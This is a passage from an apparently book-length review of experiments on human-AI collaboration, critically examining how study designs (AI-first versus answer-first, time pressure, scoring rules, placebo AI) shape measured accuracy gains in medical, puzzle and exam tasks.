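These trials all used written cases and chatbots, but Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, compared ways of combining doctors with AI on four kinds of medical image or recording. Fourteen radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee MRI scans. Forty-four medical professionals classified 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity. Sixteen orthopedists looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees assessed up to 90 short endoscopy videos.

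The researchers compared AI-first and answer-first arrangements with a third, which they call displacement. Under displacement, one doctor reads the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the doctor and the AI agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second doctor, who also does not see the AI's answer, decides between them.

| Arrangement | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 84% | 82% | not tried | not tried |
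| Answer-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |
| Doctors alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

Accuracy is highest with displacement for three examinations and with AI-first for the fourth, so Cabitza and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is always best. This is probably true, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table.

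The researchers simulated displacement by drawing pairs of doctors at random from the recorded answers, so no doctor actually worked under it. This is a sensible way to estimate its effects, but it leaves out anything that might change in practice, such as doctors taking less care because they know a colleague may check the case. Running the simulation more times also narrows the confidence intervals for displacement, but gives no more evidence about whether another 14 radiologists would get the same result.

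The simulated scores follow almost entirely from simple arithmetic. Let H be the chance that a doctor is right and A the chance that the AI is right, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. Then the chance that displacement gives the right answer is

HA + (1 − H)AH + H(1 − A)H

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the first doctor is wrong, and the third covers cases where only the AI is wrong. For the MRI scans, H is 0.76 and A is 0.80, so the three terms are about 0.61, 0.15 and 0.12. Their unrounded sum is about 87%, which matches the simulation.

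For the ECGs, the doctors' accuracy (H) is 0.54 and the AI's (A) is 0.70. The formula gives 64%, which is lower than the AI alone, because cases where the AI disagrees with the first doctor go to a second doctor who is right only about half the time. Displacement failed here because the participants were weak at reading ECGs, and it might work well with cardiologists. The difference by "type of examination" in the table therefore also reflects who took part.

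Only the MRI and ECG studies tested both AI-first and answer-first with real people, and AI-first produced better results in both, by 7 points and 16 points. The MRI result is more informative because the same radiologists worked under both arrangements. When they answered first, their accuracy barely changed after they saw the AI's answer, from 76% to 77%, even though the AI was right 80% of the time. They seem to have stuck to their first answers, which is under-reliance. On the X-rays, however, orthopedists who answered first improved from 79% to 88% with an AI slightly less accurate than they were, so they must have been fairly good at telling when to follow it.

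Accuracy also doesn't measure how many human judgments each design requires. AI-first takes one per case, and answer-first takes two from the same person. Displacement takes one, plus another whenever the doctor and the AI disagree, which happened in 32% of MRI cases. A hospital short of radiologists might prefer AI-first's 84% accuracy with one judgment per case to displacement's 87% with an average of 1.32.

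Cabitza and colleagues offer a chart for choosing an arrangement based on the doctors' accuracy, the AI's accuracy and how well doctors judge when to follow the AI. The chart matched the most accurate arrangement in all four studies. But the team took the chart's inputs from those same studies and did not test AI-first in two of them, so the chart still needs testing on new data.

### Choosing a meal

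Patients and other people without medical training also use AI for everyday decisions. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) showed 108 people pictures of two meals and asked which would be better for keeping the blood sugar of someone with type 2 diabetes stable. Each person answered 20 such questions, each in three stages. They first chose alone, then saw the AI's choice and could change theirs, and then saw one of six additional features and could change their answer again.

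The features were a written explanation, labels on the foods in the pictures, confidence figures for the AI and the user, a request for users to enter their own confidence and guess the AI's, questions to think about, and a chart of how often the AI and the user had been right so far. Eighteen people used each feature.

Chen and colleagues report counts of right and wrong answers before and after people saw the AI's choice with no additional feature. The counts imply that seeing the choice raised people's accuracy only from 64.6% to 67.5%, which is 10 points below the AI's own 77.5%.

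| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right before and after | 1,131 | 109 |
| Person changed from wrong to right | 200 | 19 |
| Person changed from right to wrong | 62 | 94 |
| Person wrong before and after | 281 | 264 |

The 10-point gap comes from what people did with the AI's answer. Bad prompts and forgotten details can't explain it, because the AI had the same pictures of the meals and nobody had to describe them. People changed their minds only 42% of the time when the AI was right and they had been wrong, and they switched to its answer 46% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right. They were about as willing to follow bad advice as good advice, and they gained only because the AI gave good advice more often.

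The six features were supposed to improve this, but the results can't show which worked best. According to the abstract, confidence figures, written explanations and the performance chart raised accuracy. According to a passage in the results, the improvements came instead from the confidence figures (p = 0.004) and the labeled pictures (p = 0.018), and the chart's effect was borderline. The confidence figures are the only feature that the paper consistently credits with a clear improvement. That finding comes from comparing one group of 18 people with their own earlier answers, so it cannot show that confidence figures work better than the other five features. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, showing a verdict with the AI's confidence produced no clear gain.

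The groups also seem to have differed before the features appeared. At the second stage, all six groups saw only the AI's choice, with no explanation. People in five of the groups appear to have changed between 7% and 18% of their answers at that point, but those in the performance-chart group changed 46%. The charts they had seen on earlier questions may have affected how they treated the AI on later ones (a form of carryover), or the recorded data may be faulty.

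Some features that explain an AI's answers can also expose its mistakes. One participant noticed that the AI had identified pizza on a plate that plainly had none, and so wanted to choose the other meal. This reaction was sensible, but an AI can mislabel a food and still pick the better meal.

### Would a better model close the gap?

A newer, better model than GPT-4 would probably help people more, but the meal study shows why the gap in performance between the model and its users could grow even as the users improve.

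In that study, people gave the right final answer about 80% of the time when the AI was right and 26% of the time when it was wrong. If a new model were right 95% of the time and people treated its answers in the same way, they would be right about 77% of the time (0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 26%). The model's accuracy would rise by 17.5 points and its users' accuracy by about 9, widening the gap between them from 10 points to 18. With a perfect model, people would still be right only about 80% of the time.

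People might follow the new model more often if they noticed that it was nearly always right, and the gap would then shrink. But a patient who asks a few questions and never learns the correct answers would have trouble noticing how accurate the model is.

Doctors who used GPT-4 scored 6 to 9 points higher in the second trial than in the first. GPT-4 alone scored slightly lower in the second trial, so a more accurate model does not explain the improvement.

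Everett and colleagues published in 2026 but recruited their doctors in the winter of 2024–25 and used GPT-4. Researchers can test a model alone much faster than they can run a trial. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 descriptions of patients to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each, and asked whether the person needed emergency care, other medical care or only self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models were not more accurate overall, although some of the models that reason at length before answering had become better at recognizing when self-care was enough. Models released since then may well do better.

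Even an excellent score on such a test would not cover everything patients do. Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had already selected and summarized the information in their cases. A patient at home has to decide which symptoms to mention, and may leave out an important one because it seems unrelated. A newer model could reduce that problem by asking the right questions before it gives advice, but researchers would have to test this with people who describe their symptoms in their own words.

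## The order and length of stages

In the second GPT-4 trial, doctors scored about the same overall whether they saw the AI's analysis before or after answering, but the trial had only 70 doctors. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared the same two orders with several hundred people and also found little difference. Time limits seem to matter more, and their effect depends on which part of the session they shorten.

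### Exam questions under two designs

The questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that developers use to test language models. Chang and colleagues chose 396 questions on mathematics at three levels, basic physics, and moral judgments about short scenarios. They recruited 650 people through Prolific for the main study and randomly assigned each a subject, a chatbot and a design. The chatbot was either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta.

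Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with the chatbot. In the answer-first design, people answered each of the nine alone before they could open the chat. In the direct-to-AI design, they could open it right away. Everyone had to send at least one message per question and couldn't paste the question in, so they had to retype it or put it in their own words. They earned ten cents for each correct answer on top of a $5 fee.

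| Subject | Chatbot | People alone | Direct to AI | Answer first | Chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary math | GPT-4o | 78% | 92% | 90% | 99% |
| High school math | GPT-4o | 41% | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| College math | GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 52% | 73% |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 55% | 84% | 84% | 97% |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73% | 79% | 78% | 72% |
| Elementary math | Llama | 81% | 86% | 90% | 88% |
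| High school math | Llama | 45% | 62% | 64% | 64% |
| College math | Llama | 40% | 46% | 48% | 41% |
| Physics | Llama | 46% | 67% | 73% | 62% |
| Moral scenarios | Llama | 79% | 72% | 74% | 49% |

The answer-first design has a statistical advantage because it gives an unaided and an aided answer from the same person to the same question. But Chang and colleagues worried that it would change how people used the chatbot. Outside a study, people usually go straight to the AI. Someone who has already worked on a problem might ask only about the step that gave them trouble, or defend their first answer.

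Accuracy was similar whether people went straight to the AI or answered first. Averaged over the five subjects, people who used GPT-4o scored 75% under both designs. People who used Llama scored 67% when they went straight to it and 70% when they answered first, and the answer-first design was ahead in all five subjects. Chang and colleagues do not report a direct test between the designs. A rough calculation from their standard errors gives a difference of 0 points for GPT-4o (interval −5 to 5) and 3 points for Llama (−2 to 9), so order could still have an effect of a few points.

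An effect of that size would change some conclusions. Average uplift from Llama is 8 points in one design and 12 in the other. GPT-4o beats Llama by 25 points when the models work alone, by 9 when people use them from the start, and by 5 when people first answer on their own. A company deciding whether to pay for the larger model might decide differently if the gap were 5 points rather than 9. A plausible explanation is that having your own answer helps most when the chatbot is often wrong, but the pattern could also be due to chance.

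The two designs were also more alike than their names suggest. Before answering each question, everyone had to read it and say how confident they were that they knew how to approach it. Even the direct-to-AI group therefore had to think about the problem a little before asking for help, a step people at home can skip.

The difference may also be small because many mistakes happened before people had good advice to accept or reject. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a related but different question or left out a number. Answering first may help people judge advice, but it doesn't correct errors or omissions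 in what they ask the chatbot.

The unaided scores have the same weakness as the doctors' trial. In the released data, about six in ten unaided answers on these subjects are first attempts by people in the answer-first group, who knew they would get to use the chatbot afterwards and may have tried less hard.

### Why a first answer can reduce over-reliance

The idea of making people answer first is older than today's chatbots. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, noted that people often accept an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong, and that adding explanations does not seem to help. They tested "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they take advice. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and another hid the suggestion until people clicked to see it.

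The steps reduced over-reliance. When the simulated AI was wrong by design, people did better with the steps than with explanations, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

The usual explanation for why this works is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose Ruth is checking a claim about the height of a dam, and the chatbot's verdict, "true", is already on the screen. She may look for reasons it could be true, find one and move on. If she has to answer first, she might look up the dam and mark the claim false. When she then sees the chatbot's verdict, she knows one of them is wrong and has a reason to check.

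Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice can anchor them to their own answers, as seems to have happened to the radiologists who read knee scans first. It is therefore a good idea when people follow bad advice too often, but a bad idea when they already ignore good advice.

Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing steps helped people more if they scored high on Need for Cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. A study that recruits people who like puzzles might therefore find a larger benefit than an employer would get from the same step. Participants also disliked the steps, and people who dislike a feature at work may find ways around it. *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, is wary of the "small nudge, big effect" impression such findings can give, partly because people have different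 reasons for what they do.

### Shortening one stage at a time

A study that has people answer before they see the AI's suggestion has two stages, and the researchers must decide how long each lasts. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied the two lengths separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. In the observation stage, people study the problem before giving a first answer. In the decision stage, they keep or change that answer after seeing the AI's suggestion.

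The effect of observation time varied by task. Decision time had a more consistent effect, with people following the AI more when they had longer to decide. Overall, people tended to stick to their first answers.

People with more time follow the AI more in an answer-first design because changing an answer takes time. They have to read the AI's suggestion, compare it with their own answer and decide that they were wrong. Hurried people are expected to take shortcuts, and the quickest thing to do in the decision stage is to keep the answer they already have. Accepting the AI's answer would have been quickest if it had been there from the start.

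The effect of the observation stage is harder to predict. Someone who has only a few seconds to look at a problem will have a weak first answer. She will probably welcome the AI's suggestion if she knows her answer is weak, but if the problem looks easier than it is, she may feel sure of a wrong answer and keep it. This could explain why Cao and colleagues' results depended so much on the task, though other explanations are possible.

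A single time limit for the whole session mixes these effects together. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a pathology experiment in which reliance, measured from 0 to 1, averaged 0.49 over 280 judgments without time pressure and 0.55 over 280 with it. This small rise is in the opposite direction to the effect of a short decision stage, and an average like this can't show whether the pressure affected people's initial judgments or their reconsideration of them.

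### The same puzzles with and without a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, so anyone could work out the answer by logic. The best medicine scored 1 point, a correct but inferior one scored half a point, and a wrong one scored nothing. The AI's suggestions would have scored 0.70 points on average.

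In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes each. Some had no AI, some saw an AI's suggestion and a short explanation with the puzzle ("AI-before"), and some saw them after giving a first answer ("AI-after"). A mixed group got one of these three arrangements at random on each puzzle. Half of the conditions had no timer. In the other half, people saw a countdown for the session and another that suggested 60 seconds for each puzzle.

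Over-reliance in the table is the share of the AI's wrong or inferior suggestions that people ended up agreeing with.

| Help | Score, no timer | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86 | | 51% | 44 | |
| AI-before | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| AI-after | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Mixed | 73% | 76 | 50% | 73% | 54 | 44% |

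Without a timer, the three kinds of help were about equally good on every measure. With a timer, the scores were still close, but AI-before was clearly the fastest and had the most over-reliance, which rose from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008).

The timer sped people up more with AI-before, probably because they could save time by accepting the AI's suggestion, whereas people in the AI-after group had to come up with an answer before seeing it. People who had plenty of time seem to have worked through the rules either way, since they took 76 seconds with AI-before and 79 with AI-after.

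So which arrangement is better depends on how the study scores people. Multiplying the average score by the number of puzzles a person could finish in 20 minutes gives about 12 points for both arrangements without a timer. With a timer, it gives about 22 points for AI-before and 17 for AI-after. But someone who copied the AI's suggestion every ten seconds would earn 84 points while giving many of the aliens the wrong medicine. Points per session is therefore a terrible measure for an emergency room, though it is reasonable for some office work.

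The AI-after group also had a longer suggested time per puzzle. Its timer allowed 60 seconds for the first answer and another 20 to revise it, compared with 60 seconds in total for the AI-before group. Some of the 14-second gap between the groups may come from this extra time rather than from the order of the stages.

Scores changed most in the group without AI, which fell from 66% to 51%. Uplift from AI-before therefore rose from 11 points to 23, even though people with the AI also scored slightly lower. However, the group without AI was small, and a rough interval for the 12-point increase runs from −2 to 26 points.

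Taken alone, the smaller experiment, with 159 people, would have suggested instead that time pressure reduces uplift a little. Each person worked both with and without the timer, in alternating five-minute blocks. People without AI scored 58% with no timer and 59% with one. Uplift from AI-before was 16 points without the timer and 13 with it.

Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked under the timer kept working in much the same way after it was removed. This carryover makes the two conditions look more alike than they are, so the researchers ran the larger experiment, in which nobody switched conditions. Chance probably contributed to the difference as well.

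Mixing kinds of help can also change how people treat each kind. Without a timer, people in the mixed group relied on wrong AI-before suggestions more than people who got AI-before every time (p = 0.001). Researchers call this a scarcity effect, because people rely more on advice they get less often. The effect disappeared under the timer, perhaps because everyone was already relying on the advice.

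Swaroop and colleagues then divided people into those who over-relied more and those who over-relied less. On hard puzzles under the timer, AI-after raised the heavy over-reliers' scores from 55% to 70%, mainly by slowing them down. For everyone else, it only added time. This analysis was exploratory and covered only part of the mixed group, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis than a finding. If it is right, which of the two arrangements works better depends on the people and the difficulty of the puzzles as well as on time pressure.

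The results fit the anchoring account fairly well, but not perfectly. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who had more time moved away from an AI's recommendation and toward their own knowledge. Cao and colleagues found the reverse, which makes sense if people start from the AI's answer in one case and from their own in the other. But over-reliance in the AI-after group rose slightly under the timer, from 36% to 44%, whereas a strong pull toward first answers would have lowered it. The rise could be noise, or it could come from the first stage, because hurried people give worse first answers and have more reason to change them.

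### A timer, or money to lose

People can feel pressure for reasons other than time. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. One group saw only the AI's answer, one also saw the words that had influenced it, and one saw a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

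Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The basic rule paid 50 cents for each correct answer. Another also deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer. The remaining rule paid the 50 cents only for correct answers given within 30 seconds, with a timer on the screen.

People who could lose money spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the AI's advice. It did them little good. Final accuracy was 55% with or without the penalty, and 52% with the timer. (These figures come from a table that lists identical accuracies for all three explanation groups. That conflicts with the text, which reports that ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy, so the accuracy figures need some caution.)

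The reviews left little room for improvement in any case. People can hardly tell these fake reviews from real ones, and Haduong and Smith chose reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, so someone who always followed it would have scored 50%. This design is useful for studying how people react to good and bad advice, but it provides little evidence about how much pressure would change uplift from an AI that is usually right.

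Haduong and Smith therefore also measured two rates that accuracy combines: how often people corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right, and how often they kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong. In the group that saw ChatGPT's explanations, both rates fell under the timer, and both drops remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Haduong and Smith interpret this as people relying more on the AI. But greater reliance alone would have led people to correct more of their mistakes and give up more of their correct answers. Instead, they corrected fewer mistakes and kept fewer correct answers, so it seems more likely that people under the timer became worse at telling good advice from bad. In signal detection terms, d′ fell, and a shift in the threshold alone would not explain the result. Some people did describe deferring to the AI, including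 one who said that in the timed cases they just went with its decision.

People under the timer took about 20 seconds on average, although they had 30. In the alien puzzles, people in the AI-before group also finished early, averaging 41 seconds when the timer suggested 60. In both experiments, many people had time to spare but hurried because they could see a clock. Displaying a timer is therefore a separate design choice from setting the length of the stage, and two studies with the same limit could get different results if only one showed the countdown.

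A small reward for correct answers seems to have a milder effect. Before the main ChatBench study, Chang and colleagues ran pilots with and without the ten-cent bonus. Accuracy was about 3 points higher with the bonus, and people who used the better models still outperformed those who used Llama.

### Waiting for the model

Participants spend some of the time in a stage waiting for the AI to reply. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) built a chat program around GPT-4o that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began to show each reply. They randomly assigned each of 240 people to one of these delays and to one kind of work, either creating things, such as a slogan, or using the chatbot for advice, for example on a friend's plan to change careers. Each person did three tasks.

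The delay did not detectably change how people used the chatbot. They sent about six messages over the three creative tasks and about five over the three advice tasks, whatever the delay. But they rated the replies as more thoughtful after a longer wait, with scores of 5.8 on a seven-point scale after 2 seconds and 6.1 after 9 or 20 seconds. They also found the replies more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Many people took the pause as a sign that the AI was thinking hard, although the same model wrote the replies in every group.

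A team that measures uplift by asking people how much the AI helped could therefore get a slightly better result from a slower model. Tan and colleagues did not score the finished work, so their experiment can't show whether waiting made the work better or worse.

Participants also had no deadline, so they could make up for delays by finishing a little later. At about two messages per task, a 20-second delay adds 40 seconds of waiting and a 2-second delay adds 4. In a two-minute stage, those 40 seconds would take up a third of the time. Replies also appeared at a fixed 25 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so a 300-token reply took another 12 seconds to arrive in full, though people could start reading before then.

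People with a deadline might respond to the delay by sending fewer messages. Twelve people said they had adapted to it even without a deadline, for instance by putting more into each message, and seven of them were in the 20-second group. More detailed messages could improve the replies, but skipping a follow-up question could leave a mistake uncorrected.

A slow server lowers uplift even if the AI's answers are the same, because the control group doesn't have to wait for the model. The lower result is accurate if users will face the same delays. If the delays come from the research team's own software, the study will underestimate the benefit of the product.

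### Ten minutes, split two ways

An invented example shows how much the length of stages could matter. People have ten minutes to find the one faulty formula in a spreadsheet. The control group works alone throughout. The AI group works alone in stage one, then sees the AI's answer in stage two and can check it and revise their own. One research team gives the AI group two minutes for stage one and eight for stage two, while another gives them eight and two.

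Suppose people working alone find the fault in 50% of cases within two minutes, 70% within eight and 75% within ten. The AI is right in 70% of cases, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. The final answer is right if the person and the AI are both right, and wrong if both are wrong. If only one is right, the person picks the correct answer with probability c, which depends on how much time they have to check.

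Let H be the person's accuracy at the end of stage one, and A the AI's accuracy. The final accuracy is then

HA + c[H(1 − A) + (1 − H)A]

The term in square brackets is the chance that exactly one of them is right. Suppose c is 0.9 when people have eight minutes to check, because they can test both formulas. With only two minutes, they can't test either, so c is 0.5.

With the 2 + 8 split, H is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.80. With the 8 + 2 split, H is 0.7 and the formula gives 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.70.

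| Split | Alone, end of stage one | Final answer | Control group | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 8 minutes | 50% | 80% | 75% | +5 points |
| 8 + 2 minutes | 70% | 70% | 75% | −5 points |

Two teams could truthfully report that they had tested the same AI on the same task with a ten-minute limit, even though one found that the AI helps and the other found that it does harm.

People do worse in the 8 + 2 split because the AI's advice replaces their last two minutes of searching, and they have no time to check it. Trusting the AI too much does not cause the harm, because people are already as accurate as the AI by the time they get its advice. They would score 70% whether they always followed it, never followed it or tossed a coin to decide.

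Whether uplift is positive or negative in the 8 + 2 split depends on how well we assume people can check answers. They would match the control group if they picked the right answer in about 62% of the cases where only one of the two is right. If the AI pointed to the faulty cell and two minutes were enough to test it, c might be 0.9 here too, and uplift would be 12 points. A feature that makes answers easier to check could therefore raise uplift more in a short stage than in a long one. A slow reply would have the opposite effect. The same applies to tests of AI oversight that limit reading time.

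The gain in the 2 + 8 split also depends on how much the AI's mistakes differ from people's. More overlap would reduce the uplift, because people would have fewer disagreements to learn from, and enough overlap would make it negative. The 8 + 2 split would stay at −5 points, because choosing at random between two answers that are each right 70% of the time gives a right answer 70% of the time, however much the mistakes overlap. But people with eight minutes for stage two could keep searching for themselves, which would increase uplift in the 2 + 8 split.

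The results would also change if the teams had no separate control group and compared each person's final answer with their first, as Everett and colleagues did for doctors who answered first. The team with the 2 + 8 split would report a 30-point gain, most of which people could have achieved alone with eight more minutes. The team with the 8 + 2 split would report no effect.

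## What participants are told and asked

In the spreadsheet example, everyone knew what counted as a right answer. Many studies instead ask for a judgment under uncertainty, where the best answer depends on the odds and on how the researchers will score it. If the instructions leave out the odds or the scoring rule, participants have to guess them. Wording can also change what people expect from an AI and, in a survey, which quantity they estimate.

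### Defining a good decision

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can't call people's decisions flawed unless those people had enough information to work out the best decision. In one of their examples, participants decide whether to book a flight, with help from an AI that predicts delays. They need to know four things:

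- the possible states, which here are "delayed" and "on time"
- the prior, or how common delays are among the flights in the study
- the signal, which is the information they get about this flight, including the AI's prediction, and how it relates to delays
- the scoring rule, or what they gain or lose for each combination of choice and outcome

An ideal participant would combine the prior and the signal into a probability q(θ) for each state θ. She would then choose the action a with the highest average score:

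best action = the a that maximizes Σ q(θ) S(a, θ)

Here S(a, θ) is the score for taking action a when the state is θ, and Σ sums over the possible states. By this standard, someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well even if it doesn't rain.

The prior probability of an outcome affects how reliable an AI's prediction is more than people might expect. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, this one has an 80% chance of being late. If only one in ten is late, the chance is 31%, because among 100 flights the AI gives 8 correct warnings and 18 false alarms. A participant who knows only that the AI is "80% accurate" can't tell which probability applies.

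The scoring rule can change which answer is best, even when everyone agrees on the odds. Hullman and colleagues give two rules for the flight study, shown here with the average result when the chance of a delay is 40%.

| Rule and choice | Flight on time | Flight delayed | Average at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs: book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 |
| Unequal costs: don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 | +$0.02 |
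| Equal costs: book | $0 | −$0.50 | −$0.20 |
| Equal costs: don't book | −$0.50 | $0 | −$0.30 |

The participant should turn the flight down under the first rule and book it under the second. The two rules lead to different choices whenever the chance of a delay is between 36% and 50%.

Results can be misleading when researchers pay participants by one rule and analyze their answers by another. Suppose a team pays by a rule that penalizes some mistakes more than others but reports accuracy, which treats all mistakes alike. Over 100 flights with a 40% chance of delay, a participant who declines every flight earns about $2 and is 40% accurate, while one who books every flight loses about $10 and is 60% accurate. If the AI had predicted "on time" for every flight, the team would also count 60 cases of under-reliance against the participant who declined them all, although she did what the payment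 rule rewarded.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), a preprint, presents an earlier version of the argument using decisions about releasing defendants. Its scoring rule penalizes needless detention most, so detention is the better choice only when the chance of reoffending is above 63%. If decisions were scored on accuracy, the threshold would be 50%.

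In signal detection terms, the prior and the scoring rule determine the best threshold. If a study states neither, it can measure how far an interface moves people's threshold, but it can't show that the new threshold is worse.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021 to see how often researchers give participants the information they need. In 39 of the studies, the task had a correct answer, and in all 39 the researchers drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions. Only 7 of these studies gave participants enough information in every condition, while 3 did so in some conditions, 25 did not in any, and 4 reported too little to tell. In 25 of the 39 studies, researchers also scored answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants.

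Two of the paper's authors divided the 46 studies between them and discussed the hard cases, so many of these classifications rest mainly on one person's reading. The shortfall is large enough that a few misclassified papers would not change the conclusion. However, the sample predates ChatGPT, so the share could be different today.

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers who rely on participants' own sense of how often planes are late are grading how well those beliefs match the flights the researchers chose. This seems right, especially since researchers often select cases to control how often the AI is wrong. Haduong and Smith, for example, chose hotel reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half, which participants could not have known from experience with hotels. The requirement matters less when people can check the answer themselves, as when finding a faulty formula.

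The criticism applies only partly to uplift itself. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can show that an AI raised accuracy even if participants had no prior and no scoring rule, though researchers can't then conclude that people without the AI decided badly. The size of the uplift may still depend on the goals participants imagined. If half of them try to avoid delays above all else and the other half try to book as many flights as possible, the average combines results from two different tasks.

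Full instructions can also reveal that a study makes no sense. Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment that asks people whether they would vote in a simulated election and pays them if their candidate wins, but the simulation ignores their votes. If voting cost money and the researchers explained the simulation properly, participants who understood it would never vote, so the share who voted would measure confusion.

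### Telling people they have an AI

An expectancy effect is a change that comes from what people expect of a treatment. In drug trials, researchers control for it by giving some patients a placebo. In an uplift study, participants usually know whether they have a chatbot, so the measured uplift includes both the effect of its answers and any effect of knowing they have it.

Researchers can isolate the effect of believing that an AI is involved by telling people about one that doesn't exist. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues told people that an AI would watch them through their webcam, judge their stress and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty. The webcam came on, but nothing adjusted the puzzles.

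In the second of two experiments, 75 people each attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with it and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24 both times (61.2% and 60.8%), with no detectable difference. Afterwards, they still rated their performance higher with the AI.

That result doesn't rule out a sizable effect. A rough calculation from the reported test gives a difference of 0.4 points with an interval from −5 to 6, and several of the uplifts in the medical and fact-checking studies were no larger than 6 points. The first experiment, in which 255 people worked under one condition each, also showed no clear effect on performance. People solved 71% of puzzles with no AI, 68% with the webcam story and 71% when they believed the system was adapting to their errors. Only the story about errors clearly raised their expectations.

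Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more help from the AI gained more (r = 0.28 in the second experiment). They see this as partial support for an effect of expectations on performance. But they did not randomly assign these differences in expectation, so other differences between people could explain the correlation.

In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) varied what they told participants about an AI. In each trial, participants pressed a key to identify which of two letters had flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. The researchers randomly assigned 64 people to one of two descriptions of an AI that supposedly adjusted the pace of the task. One said that the AI had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The other said that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress. Everyone then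 did 200 trials with the AI supposedly on and 200 with it supposedly off.

People expected to do better with the AI "on", whichever description they had read. They averaged 604 milliseconds per response and 90.1% accuracy with it "on", compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% with it "off". The description did not clearly affect speed or accuracy.

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that many studies may have been skewed in favor of AI. Effects of 7 milliseconds and 0.7 percentage points are weak support for such a broad conclusion, especially since practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment.

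The evidence that performance changed at all is also weaker than it looks. The main analysis pooled about 22,500 key presses and allowed for differences in people's overall speed, but not for differences in how much the supposed AI affected them. This can make an average effect look too certain. Kloft and colleagues report a standardized effect of 0.12 for speed. A simple paired comparison of the 58 people in the performance analysis would then give a t-value of about 0.9, which could easily be due to chance.

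A negative description may still lower people's expectations of the AI if they have to pass a quiz on it. In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description, and 46 of them had to pass a quiz on it before continuing. Those 46 rated the help they expected at 4.6 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, compared with 5.1 for the others, and they no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI. The follow-up ended before anyone did the task, so it can't show whether performance would have changed.

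This suggests that in the imaginary fact-checking study, telling Ruth that the chatbot sometimes makes mistakes may do little unless the team makes sure she understands the warning. Two studies could use the same warning but leave participants with quite different expectations if only one tested whether they had understood it.

A newer experiment again found higher expectations without better performance. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In one round, the students believed AI was smoothing the cursor's path, and in another, they believed it was using signals from a sensor on their left hand. They expected to do better in both than with the plain mouse, but their speed, accuracy, perceived workload and ratings of the mouse did not detectably change.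 The team chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could have missed a small one.

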